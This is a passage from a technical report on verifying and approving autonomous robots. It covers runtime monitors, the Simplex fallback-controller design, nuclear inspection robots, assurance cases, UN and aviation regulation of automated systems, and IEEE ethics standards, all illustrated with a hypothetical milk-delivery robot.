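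The monitors also reported violations when nobody had injected a fault. In simulation, the arm met every requirement. On the physical test bed, the gripper could not always reach its maximum force of 180 N, and a safety mode stopped the arm from pulling the target the required 0.3 m. (The paper's text gives this distance in centimetres, but its requirements table uses metres, which fits the experiment better.) The researchers relaxed the requirements to a force of 100–180 N and a minimum pull of 0.2 m.

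Relaxing a requirement to suit the hardware is reasonable if the new value is still adequate for the task, and the researchers chose the new force range based on experiments. The study injected only one fault, so it provides little evidence of how many faults the monitors would catch. It provides stronger evidence that monitors can expose bad requirements, which the proofs had not done because they covered only the software.

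### Monitoring whether a proof applies

A monitor can also check whether the real software behaves as a proof assumes. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) does this for the controller of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The controller steers towards a series of waypoints, which are points on the planned route that each have a target speed.

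Ishii first used the theorem prover KeYmaera X on a simplified model of the car. The proof shows that the car stays in a narrow corridor leading to the waypoint, that it has roughly the right speed if it arrives, and that some sequence of commands will get it there. The monitor then reads the car's position, heading and speed, the waypoint's position and speed, and the controller's steering and acceleration commands. It checks that these values stay within what the model allows, for example that acceleration and braking never exceed 1.5 m/s².

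Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, using a simple simulator and a more detailed one, and divided the recordings into between about 2,000 and 2,800 stretches per simulator. The table shows the results when "reached" means passing within 0.2 m of the waypoint at a speed within 0.8 m/s of the target:

| Outcome | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state outside the model | 9.4% | 11.2% |
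| All checks passed, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All checks passed, waypoint missed | 0% | 0% |
| A check failed, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A check failed, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

At every tolerance tested, the car reached the waypoint whenever all the checks passed. This adds useful evidence, because the proof shows only that suitable commands exist, not that Autoware will choose them. But about one stretch in ten began in a state the proof does not cover. The two simulators also produced no logs for 7 and 19 tasks respectively, and runs in the detailed one tended to fail on very tight bends, so the results are weakest for the hardest driving. The proof covers route following, and Ishii leaves collision avoidance for later work. The monitoring again used recorded logs. Ishii considers it light enough to run live but did not measure the overhead.

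### The two-controller design

To act on a warning, a robot needs a second controller to fall back on. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, provides one. An advanced controller, which may be unverified, drives the robot most of the time. A decision module checks each command from this controller and, if necessary, hands control to a simpler baseline controller that engineers have verified. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that such designs become more important as controllers use more machine learning.

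The decision module has to act before the robot breaks a rule. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the robot safe from then on. A milk robot travelling at 1.5 m/s, 10 cm from a wall, is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the robot can no longer stop in time.

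Suppose the robot is d metres from the wall, travelling at speed v, and the advanced controller proposes an acceleration a for the next e seconds. The baseline controller brakes at b. It must take over if

d − (ve + ae²/2) ≤ (v + ae)²/(2b)

The left side is the distance that would remain after the proposed command, and the right side is the distance the robot would then need to brake. With the highest possible acceleration, this gives the same limit as the safe-distance formula used in the proof for ground robots. Checking the actual command lets the robot go closer. With v = 1.5 m/s, b = 1 m/s² and e = 0.5 s:

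| Distance now | Proposed command | Distance left | Braking distance | Who controls the robot next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | Speed up at 0.5 m/s² | 1.19 m | 1.53 m | Baseline |
| 2.00 m | Keep the same speed | 1.25 m | 1.13 m | Advanced |
| 1.25 m | Keep the same speed | 0.50 m | 1.13 m | Baseline |

In the last case, the baseline controller starts braking 1.25 m from the wall and stops with 12.5 cm to spare. A common shortcut ignores the proposed command and switches at a fixed margin based on how fast the state can change in one period. This is easier to compute, but here the baseline controller would take over at about 2.4 m.

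The robot also needs a rule for when to return control to the advanced controller. Once it has stopped 12.5 cm from the wall, its state is recoverable again, so the advanced controller could immediately move it forward and trigger another stop. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) avoids this repeated switching by keeping the robot under the baseline controller until it has stabilised.

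Engineers disagree about how much of this they must verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that puts most of the effort into the backup controller and the switching logic. The backup can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, it is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The other school requires no proof of the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. For the milk robot, the decision module would test a plan such as "keep going for half a second, then brake", and allow the first step only if the whole plan ended safely. If the next plan failed the test, the robot would carry out the braking it had already checked. In one case study in the paper, this method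 prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

Black-box checking allows more capable backup controllers, but it needs an accurate prediction every time, early enough to act on. The alternative is to work out beforehand the region of states from which the backup can recover, which is harder when the backup is complicated. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the quality of the switching logic still depends on how well engineers can describe this region.

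### Why a nuclear robot needs a separate safety system

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the two-controller guarantee holds only if the decision module and the baseline controller run in every control cycle. The original design protects the robot from a faulty advanced controller, but not from a crash of the computer that runs the decision module and both controllers.

For this reason, safety systems in the nuclear industry must be physically separate from and independent of the control system. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, give the example of a hypothetical robot that surveys a spent-fuel storage pond. Whiskers around the robot press switches when they touch something, and the switches cut power to the propellers. The whiskers would work even if the navigation software had crashed or the camera had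 failed, and they are simple enough for engineers to estimate how often they would fail.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a more flexible safety system for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, while a small agent program monitors the laser readings and sends a stop command if an obstacle comes within 5 cm. A third program passes on the navigation software's speed commands, or replaces them with zero when the agent has sent a stop command. They model-checked the agent and verified the logic of the third program in Dafny. In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time they moved an obstacle into its path.

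The prototype did not achieve the intended separation between the agent and the navigation software. The agent ran outside ROS and in a different programming language, but both systems used the same laser and computer. A laser fault that hid a barrel from the navigation software would also hide it from the agent. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to use separate computers and sensors in a final version.

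The proof about the agent shows only that whenever the agent believes the robot is too close to something, it will eventually believe that the robot has stopped. It does not show that the robot stops in time, because the model checker could not express a deadline. Nor does it show that the robot stops at all, because the agent adopts the second belief as soon as it has sent the stop command, even if the brakes have failed. The 5 cm threshold also does not vary with speed, and a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² can stop within 5 cm only if it is travelling at about 0.3 m/s or less.

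### Choosing what to do after a warning

Leahy and colleagues pointed out, in discussing weakened brakes, that a monitor can detect a problem without being able to determine how to respond. If wet leaves reduce the milk robot's braking from 1 to 0.8 m/s² and the baseline controller still takes over when the robot is 1.25 m from the wall, the robot will hit the wall at 0.5 m/s.

A monitor could detect the change during earlier, gentler stops by comparing the expected loss of speed with the actual one. The robot could then brake sooner, slow to 1.34 m/s to restore its original braking distance, or return home. The right response depends on the cause, which the monitor cannot identify. Leaves may affect only a few metres of pavement, whereas worn brakes stay weak until somebody repairs them. A lasting fault also undermines the assurance case that justified using the robot, so somebody may have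 to revise that case.

Stopping is the usual fallback, but it can be dangerous. Benjumea and colleagues warn that their robot might stop near a hazard. The milk robot faces this danger when it crosses a road. Crossing a 6 m road takes four seconds, and a robot that stops halfway may be in the path of a car. Standing in the road is therefore not a recoverable state, so the baseline controller must be able to finish the crossing by itself. The decision module must check that it can before the robot leaves the kerb. But a baseline controller that can cross a road needs to steer and detect traffic, which makes it much harder to verify than one that only brakes.

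One solution is to rank several fallbacks and try the most useful first. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a nuclear inspection robot with three modes. It normally patrols. In "caution" mode it slows down to save energy and limit its exposure to radiation. In "emergency retrieval" mode it halts and waits for someone to recover it. A controller with three modes is small enough to check thoroughly, but the last mode could require people to enter the radioactive area that the robot was meant to keep them out of. In *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification*, a rover that detects too much radiation drives to the entrance for decontamination instead, which is better if it can still drive safely.

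Anderson and Dennis combine the two ideas. In their more advanced design, rule-based software steers the pond robot away from an obstacle, and a timer can trigger a complete stop if the software reacts too slowly. The stop is a simpler fallback that limits the damage if the steering fails. In 2023 they judged that suitable languages and tools for the steering software did not yet exist, but that the whiskers were already usable. IEEE 7009, a standard published in 2024, sets out principles for fail-safe design of this kind, but engineers still have to rank the fallbacks for each robot and the place where it operates.

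### False alarms

A monitor can make a robot useless by stopping it too often. If the milk robot's monitor makes ten checks a second and one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the robot will stop needlessly 3.6 times an hour. If real danger arises once every 100 hours, there will be 360 false alarms for each real one. Anderson and Dennis warn that frequent triggering wears out components and encourages operators to ignore the safety system or turn it off.

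Engineers can require three bad readings in a row before the robot stops. This filters out isolated errors, but not a reflection from a shop window that lasts for many readings. It also delays the stop by 0.2 seconds, during which the robot travels 30 cm.

Loosening the limits does not always reduce false alarms. In Ishii's results for the simple simulator, about one in six stretches with a failed check was a false alarm, meaning the car still reached its waypoint. When Ishii widened the speed tolerance from 0.8 to 3.2 m/s, that share rose to three in four, because more stretches counted as successful but many of them still failed a check. The limits therefore have to match how accurately the controller drives.

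It is often better to improve the main controller so that the safety system rarely has to act. When their robot kept coming too close to walls in simulation, Benjumea and colleagues adjusted the navigation software to avoid unsafe areas, but the safety system still triggered several times.

### Unfamiliar inputs and outdated models

All the monitors described so far check written rules. A learned component can also fail without breaking them, because it receives an input unlike its training data. In their 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues give the examples of people carrying umbrellas and new kinds of road furniture.

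To detect unfamiliar inputs, engineers can record the numbers that a network computes internally for its training images. In operation, a detector measures how far the numbers for each new image are from the recorded ones, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also causes more false alarms. If the detector flags 5 per cent of ordinary images and the camera takes ten images a second, there will be a false alarm every two seconds on average.

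The network may also correctly recognise something unfamiliar, such as a person under an umbrella, or make a mistake about something that looks familiar. In the workshop report's example, a car could mistake a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is therefore more useful for slowing the robot down or asking for help than for deciding whether the network is right.

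Noticing that the robot's model of the world has become wrong is even harder. Leahy and colleagues argue that neither runtime monitors nor detectors of unfamiliar inputs are designed for this. Ishii's study partly addresses the problem with a monitor that compares the software's behaviour with a model. The same approach would reveal weak brakes, and a monitor caught the broken assumption about drivers in the cruise control example. But this approach works only for quantities that the model includes and the robot can measure. It could not detect dirt on a lens if the model did not include dirt and the images still looked normal.

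Some changes do not show up in any single observation. Suppose the model assumes that a pedestrian steps out in front of the robot on one trip in 10,000, and the true rate doubles because people have learned that the robot always stops. Each incident still fits the model. To detect the change with reasonable confidence, engineers would need records of about 100,000 trips, which would include about 20 incidents where the model predicts 10. A single robot making ten trips a day would need 27 years to collect that many records, but a fleet of 1,000 such robots could pool theirs and reach the total in ten days.

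## Assembling the evidence for approval

Before a robot goes into service, somebody has to decide whether its proofs, test results and monitors are enough to approve it. Developers often present this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers call it a safety case when it covers only safety.

### An assurance case for the milk robot

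The top claim might be that the robot is acceptably safe to deliver milk in one district, on dry pavements, in daylight, with signals at every crossing. Nobody can test that directly, so the developers divide it into claims that they can support separately. For collisions with people, the claims might be:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot is never moving when it touches somebody, if it detects people at 6 m | Machine-checked proof | People move at up to 1.5 m/s; the brakes achieve at least 1 m/s² |
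| 2. The robot detects people at 6 m | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss | The encounters resemble those on the street |
| 3. The robot stops safely if its brakes weaken or rain begins | Monitors, tested with injected faults | The monitors' own sensors work |

A full case would need further branches for crossing roads, battery fires and other hazards. It would also need a reason to believe that the list of hazards is complete, because true claims about the listed hazards do not establish the top claim if the developers have missed another hazard.

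Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions. Farrell and colleagues describe using GSN to break down the mission of an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. They added bowtie diagrams, which show a hazard's causes on one side, its consequences on the other and the safeguards between them.

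Developers also have to decide how much the safety case should cover. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) considers a driverless vehicle both as part of a transport service and over its whole life, from development through maintenance to scrapping. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, a case that follows the UL 4600 standard should cover infrastructure and processes as well as the vehicle. For the milk robot, this broader case would also cover the person who replaces its brake pads.

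Suppose a reviewer points out that a child can run at 2 m/s. At the robot's top speed of 1.5 m/s, the formula behind the proof requires it to detect people from 5.7 m away if they move at up to 1.5 m/s, and from 6.8 m away if they move at up to 2 m/s. The tests covered only 6 m. The proof is still valid and the test results are still accurate, but together they no longer support the top claim. The developers could run new tests at 7 m or limit the robot to 1.25 m/s, which reduces the required distance to 5.8 m. Anyone moving faster than 2 m/s, such as a teenager on a scooter, would raise the same doubt.

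### Why strong pieces of evidence can make a weak case

The proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, but does not show how often they hold. The tests help to estimate that. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 test encounters without a miss support a claim that the robot misses fewer than one person in 1,000. If it passes 50 people on each trip, it could still miss one every 20 trips. Most of those misses would be harmless, but the proof about stopping does not protect anyone the robot fails to detect. The top claim can therefore be no stronger than the detection tests allow, even with a better proof. The monitors support a third kind of claim, about what happens after an assumption fails, but only for the assumptions they check.

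Doubts about individual claims also add up. If an assessor considers each of the three claims 95 per cent likely to be true, the probability that all three are true could be as low as 85 per cent. With 20 such claims, it would be about 36 per cent if the claims were independent, and could be lower if they were not.

Two pieces of evidence for the same claim can fail together if they share an assumption. The proof and a simulation might both take the braking rate to be at least 1 m/s². If this figure has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 5 per cent chance that both will mislead. Measuring the braking rate on a real pavement would reduce this doubt, but a second simulation with the same figure would not.

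*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous places, recommends applying the strongest methods to the most critical components. It also advises against connecting a machine learning classifier to the motors without a more analysable "governor" to check its output. A laser that stops the milk robot for any obstacle would act as such a governor, and claim 2 would then depend less on a neural network. The white paper also recommends tracing each requirement through the design to the finished robot, so that a regulator can see whether a test checks the property the claim depends on.

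### Three layers of decisions

A regulator could ask for different evidence about different kinds of decision. Fisher and colleagues propose a framework with three layers, which the following table applies to the milk robot:

| Layer | Example | What a regulator can supply | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions: low-level responses to the surroundings | Braking for an obstacle | Standard interfaces for sensing and acting | Proofs about motion, physical tests, monitors |
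| Rules: explicit rules for normal situations | Waiting for the signal at a crossing | Rules written in logic | Model checking of the robot's decisions |
| Principles: priorities for situations where no rule fits, or where a rule may have to give way | Crossing against the signal to let an ambulance crew through | Principles and their order of priority | Checks on the ranking, trial scenarios |

An ordinary autopilot that keeps an aircraft on course belongs to the Reactions layer. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues knew of no industrial-strength system in the Rules layer. They suggested that autopilots could reach it if aviation authorities published the rules of the air in machine-readable form. Only human pilots had reached the Principles layer, through the judgement known as airmanship.

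Software in the Rules layer depends on two translations, one from the physical surroundings into symbols and the other from written regulations into logic. Regulators could remove the need for the second translation by publishing the logic themselves. They would have to add many requirements that regulations for people leave out, such as prohibitions on things any human operator would know never to do. They would also have to specify how much work the system must handle, because an automated air traffic controller could otherwise keep aircraft apart by grounding them all.

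The framework is most useful for showing that an authority cannot ask for the same kind of proof at every level. Its weakest point is the boundary between Rules and Principles, because somebody has to define when a situation is exceptional enough for the robot to consider breaking a rule. A robot that misjudges this could cross against the signal for no good reason, so that judgement needs its own evidence. The framework also suits software with separate, readable components better than a robot steered by one large network, which may have no identifiable set of rules to check.

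At the Principles layer, regulators also need the public, companies and governments to agree on what the robot should do. Fisher and colleagues suggest that it would be hard even to divide behaviour clearly into acceptable, unacceptable and disputed.

### Licensing machines as people are licensed

The 2014 working group suggested approving machines in steps, as aviation authorities do with pilots. The milk robot might first be approved for a fenced yard, then for pavements with an escort, then for working alone in one dry district, and finally for rain and crossings without signals.

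Staging limits the harm that an unproven robot can do, but each stage provides evidence only about the conditions in that stage. A perfect record on dry pavements would reveal very little about how the robot would perform on wet ones, so the developers would still need other evidence before moving it to the next stage.

Fisher and colleagues use human licences in another way, as a source of requirements. Where a machine takes over a job that needs a licence, they examine what the licence tests, what it takes for granted, which laws apply and what controls the person uses. Some tests need to change, such as the written exam. It works for people because their memory is limited, but software could store every answer without being able to apply any of them, so the software should instead have to use the knowledge in realistic scenarios.

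Examiners also assume many things about people that they never test. A pilot wants to survive the flight, may recognise that an unfamiliar noise is a bad sign, and knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. For an autonomous system, developers would have to turn any of these that matter into requirements. They would also have to specify some priorities. For example, a drone that is about to crash should warn air traffic control and enter a forbidden but unpopulated area rather than obey the boundary and come down in a town.

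A short driving test is informative because an examiner can assume that somebody who reads one stop sign can read the next. That assumption is unsafe for neural networks, since verification tools have found invisible changes to images that make traffic sign networks classify them differently. Engineers, however, can test the same software thousands of times and apply the results to every identical copy, although every copy also shares any fault.

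A licence also works because drivers can lose it. The UK Government says in a policy paper that Britain licenses drivers as competent and then holds them accountable for their actions, and that self-driving vehicles need new mechanisms to hold the systems and the organisations behind them accountable. In practice, this has to mean holding the organisations accountable, because a fine or a ban can change how a company behaves but does not deter software.

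### Approval on the road

The UN rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, make the safety case central to approval. They consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation, which have the same technical requirements, as the security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*. Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Under the Global Technical Regulation, each country writes the requirements into its own law. The vehicle categories that GlobalAutoRegs lists for Regulation No. 185 include cars, buses and lorries, but a milk robot on the pavement would fall outside them.

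UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the UN commission that hosts the negotiations, requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test the automated system in simulation and on tracks and real roads, present a safety case, and monitor the system after release. The automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This is a higher standard than the human average in most crash statistics.

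The rules contain few fixed thresholds. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records an explanation by Japan's representative in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Sidley quotes the draft's requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The draft set no numerical limit for determining when a manufacturer had demonstrated this.

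This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it could lead two authorities to different decisions on the same evidence. Officials have therefore been writing a guide to interpreting the regulation. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), they expected to restructure and refine the draft before a meeting in September. Some definitions are also unsettled. In May, experts discussed whether "other road user" should include animals, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

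In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate afterwards. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that NHTSA is investigating Tesla's driverless Cybercab taxis in Austin, while Amazon's Zoox obtained an exemption from the existing standards. The UN rules do not automatically change American law. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the US government is working on its own requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave.

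A safety case for a road vehicle can include formal proof, because the UN rules let manufacturers choose how to argue that the vehicle is safe. But the rules require all three kinds of testing, so a proof can supplement the tests but not replace them. Manufacturers may therefore see little commercial reason to produce a proof.

UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times gave January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185 because countries normally have six months to object to a new regulation of this type. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

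### Approval in the air

Aviation authorities, which approve aircraft designs before they enter service, have more experience with formal proof. DO-178C, the main standard for conventional aircraft software, has had a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, since 2011. The supplement lets developers replace some tests with proofs, though they still have to test the software on its real hardware.

Learned components fit this system badly because, under the existing standards, engineers must trace each piece of code to a requirement, and a network's behaviour comes from training data. Nobody can write a requirement that specifies what a runway looks like in a camera image, just as nobody can write one for a pedestrian, so proofs are of limited use here.

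In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains. It includes supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 alongside a proposed third issue of its guidance on AI, so the framework was not yet complete.

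The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, is also late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on the subject since 2019. Their slides from August gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the committee's next meeting is on 7 December.

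Road regulators have created a route to approval for vehicles with no human driver, while aviation regulators are still settling the rules for AI that works beside a pilot. This is probably because the two sectors compare the machines with different things. Airliners already crash very rarely, so a new component can easily make flying more dangerous, whereas a driverless car only has to improve on human drivers, who cause many accidents. Aviation's approach gives developers more detailed instructions. The road approach lets companies begin sooner but relies heavily on the quality of each safety case and of the people who assess it.

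### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case describes the robot and its surroundings at one point in time, and both will change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, published in November 2025, cites a survey which found that engineers mostly maintain these cases by hand, which is expensive and prone to error. The paper proposes labelling each claim so that software can trace the evidence, assumptions and monitors that the claim depends on.

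The framework has three phases. During design, verification results go into the argument as evidence. In operation, monitors check the assumptions, and the software reopens a claim if one fails. It can also reopen a claim when a confidence score drops below a threshold, such as 0.95. After a change to the robot, engineers classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. They then decide which evidence to renew first, based on its cost and importance for safety.

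Suppose a monitor finds that the milk robot's brakes now achieve only 0.8 m/s². This breaks an assumption of claim 1, so the software reopens the claim. The proof holds for any braking rate, so the engineers only have to put the new figure into its formula. At the reduced top speed of 1.25 m/s, the robot needs to detect a running child 6.8 m away, so the 6 m detection tests are no longer enough. New tests might take weeks. Until they are done, the robot could travel at 1 m/s, which reduces the required distance to 5.7 m.

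So far, the researchers have built only the design phase of the framework for their three-mode nuclear inspection robot. Their tool automatically rewrites part of the argument when results from the probabilistic model checker PRISM change, but engineers still have to link results from the second verification tool by hand. Nobody has yet shown that the complete framework would keep a case accurate for a robot in daily use.

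Automatic updates may also make a case look more trustworthy than it is, because the tool can replace an old result with a new one but cannot detect a hazard that the argument omits. The UN rules will require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles and report on their performance, and those reports could reveal hazards that the original case left out.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

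Developers write an assurance case to show that their product is acceptable, so they may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The best-known example involves a conventional aircraft, a British military Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed the danger that destroyed it.

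Defenders of assurance cases recommend independent review. The draft UN rules required regular independent audits of manufacturers' safety management and let authorities demand demonstrations or further tests. The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group also wanted to prevent developers from writing the tests their own systems must pass. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave criticised for failing in the role.

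Review is valuable only if reviewers reject unsound cases. Suppose half of all submitted cases are sound, and reviewers approve 95 per cent of those. If reviewers also approve 40 per cent of the unsound cases, an approved case has a 70 per cent chance of being sound. If they share the developers' assumptions and approve 90 per cent of the unsound cases, the chance is only 51 per cent, barely higher than the 50 per cent without review.

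Another remedy is to write the counter-arguments into the assurance case. Reviewers list every reason why a claim might be false, such as the running child, and the developers must answer each one or mark it as unresolved. Two studies offer some indirect evidence for this approach. Readers in Siu and colleagues' experiment tended to approve faulty specifications, whereas experts in Kolyakov and colleagues' small trial repaired rules faster when they saw a clearer example of the failure. Specific counterexamples therefore seem more useful than another careful reading, but neither study tested complete assurance cases.

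Some researchers try to measure confidence in the argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance* draws on three methods:

- Bayesian networks calculate how each new piece of evidence changes the probability that a claim is true.
- Dempster–Shafer theory leaves room for ignorance. An assessor might assign 0.7 to a claim being true and 0.1 to its being false, and leave 0.2 uncommitted.
- Baconian methods count how many of the identified doubts the developers have resolved.

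A number can make doubts easier to compare, but it can also encourage teams to list only a few easy ones. By the Baconian count, a team that lists five easy doubts and resolves four scores 80 per cent, while a more careful team that lists 20 and resolves 15 scores 75 per cent. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed ways of calculating confidence. They found that the techniques could give implausible results, and that their supporters usually offered worked examples instead of controlled experiments.

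Independent review and explicit counter-arguments are therefore the better safeguards for now, although neither has strong evidence behind it. Regulators could test them by planting known flaws in a sample of assurance cases and counting how many the reviewers find, much as engineers inject faults into a robot to check its monitors.

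## How a verification committee relates to ethics standards

An assurance case can be sound and still leave out something people care about, such as the privacy of passers-by whom a robot films. Ethics standards could help developers find such concerns and turn them into requirements. Some members of the technical committee write these standards, though the committee itself does not. The committee's methods could help check whether robots meet them.

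### Who writes the standards

The technical committee brings researchers together through seminars, workshops and its roadmap. Writing standards is not among its stated aims, and it issues none.

An IEEE standard begins as a project that one of the IEEE's societies sponsors and the Standards Board of the IEEE Standards Association authorises. A working group under the association writes a draft, a separate group votes on it, and the board decides whether to approve it. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of IEEE 7000, explains that the writers are unpaid volunteers who need not belong to the IEEE. The IEEE runs the process but does not test whether a standard's contents are accurate or its judgements sound. Using a standard is voluntary, although laws and regulations can refer to one.

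The process can be slow. The board authorised IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design, in June 2017. Voting ran from November 2023 to March 2024, and the standard came out that July, seven years after the project began.

The Robotics and Automation Society, to which the technical committee belongs, has a separate standing committee for standards, which sponsored IEEE 7007 and co-sponsored IEEE 7001. If members of the technical committee wanted a new standard, they would probably have to propose it to the standards committee or to a similar body in another society.

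The IEEE 7000 series grew out of an ethics initiative that the Standards Association launched in 2016. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who co-chaired one of the initiative's groups, wrote in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) that its members included philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and diplomats as well as engineers. The technical committee's roadmap group was much narrower, with nine authors who all worked in computing or engineering departments, technology companies or government laboratories.

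### The main ethics standards

| Standard | Current edition | Subject | What somebody can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | September 2021 | A design process for ethical values | Whether developers carried out the steps and kept the records |
| IEEE 7001 | March 2022 | Levels of transparency | Whether a robot or its documents have the features a level requires |
| IEEE 7007 | November 2021 | Shared definitions for ethical robots | Whether a description uses the terms consistently |
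| IEEE 7009 | July 2024 | Fail-safe design | Whether the robot's fail-safe mechanisms meet the requirements |
| BS 8611 | 2023 | Ethical hazards of robots | Whether developers looked for hazards and reduced the risks |

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, has five main processes. Developers applying it to the milk robot would first describe where the robot will work and whom it will affect. They would then ask those people which values are at stake, and rank the answers. Next they would turn the values into requirements, and design the robot to reduce the risk of violating them. The last process covers what the developers tell people about the first four.

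The method uses ethical theories to prompt people for values they might not otherwise mention. People asked about consequences might point out that several robots at once would crowd a narrow pavement. Those asked about character might point out that some customers would stop walking to the shop, and that for a few of them this walk is their only outing of the day.

IEEE 7001 defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The IEEE published it in March 2022; the 2021 in its full number, 7001-2021, is the year it was approved. The IEEE intends it as an "umbrella" from which others can develop narrower standards, such as ones for vehicles or medical devices. It does not advise designers on how to make a system transparent.

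Minimal compliance with 7001 is easy. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft that preceded the final text. Under that draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and a manual explaining how a robot behaves in different circumstances is enough for level 1 for users. Almost any robot on sale could therefore comply. Winfield and colleagues warn that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading, and want every assessment to list the level reached for each group.

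The IEEE published its 7007 standard in November 2021. It consists of ontologies, which are sets of defined concepts and the relations between them, written in a formal logic that software can process. StandICT.eu's *IEEE 7007 Ontologies for Ethically Driven Robotics and Automation* lists the four areas the standard covers: norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency and accountability, and the handling of ethical violations. Shared definitions could help a solver recognise when two SLEEC rules use different words for the same event. The working group that wrote 7007 is now writing P7007.1, which will define and classify the risks of AI systems.

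IEEE 7009 covers what a machine does when something fails. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace, the chair of the standard's working group, calls it a "requirement-based framework" and introduces a public list of 505 sources connected with the work. Wallace warns readers not to assume that every source influenced the standard. According to a description on StandICT.eu, the draft was to include a way to grade how safely a system fails, from weak to strong. Such a scale would be useful for comparing robots, but the IEEE's summary of the published standard does not mention one.

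An extension, P7009.1, is not yet a published standard. According to IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, the board authorised the project on 12 November 2024. It will cover how to intervene when a system in operation behaves anomalously, the same problem posed by the car with weakened brakes.

The current edition of BS 8611, a British Standards Institution (BSI) standard, replaced *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) in March 2023. It offers guidance on finding ethical hazards and reducing the risks they create. According to BSI (2023), these hazards include psychological and social harm as well as physical harm. Winfield and colleagues describe an ethical risk assessment of a fictional robot teddy bear that found several of them, including a child becoming addicted to the toy or believing that it cares for them. The 2016 edition had a clause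 on verification and validation, so BSI evidently expected somebody to check the results.

In addition to these five, Fisher and colleagues (2020) listed IEEE projects on data privacy and on "nudging", meaning a machine's attempts to influence a person's behaviour or emotions.

### Checking a process and checking behaviour

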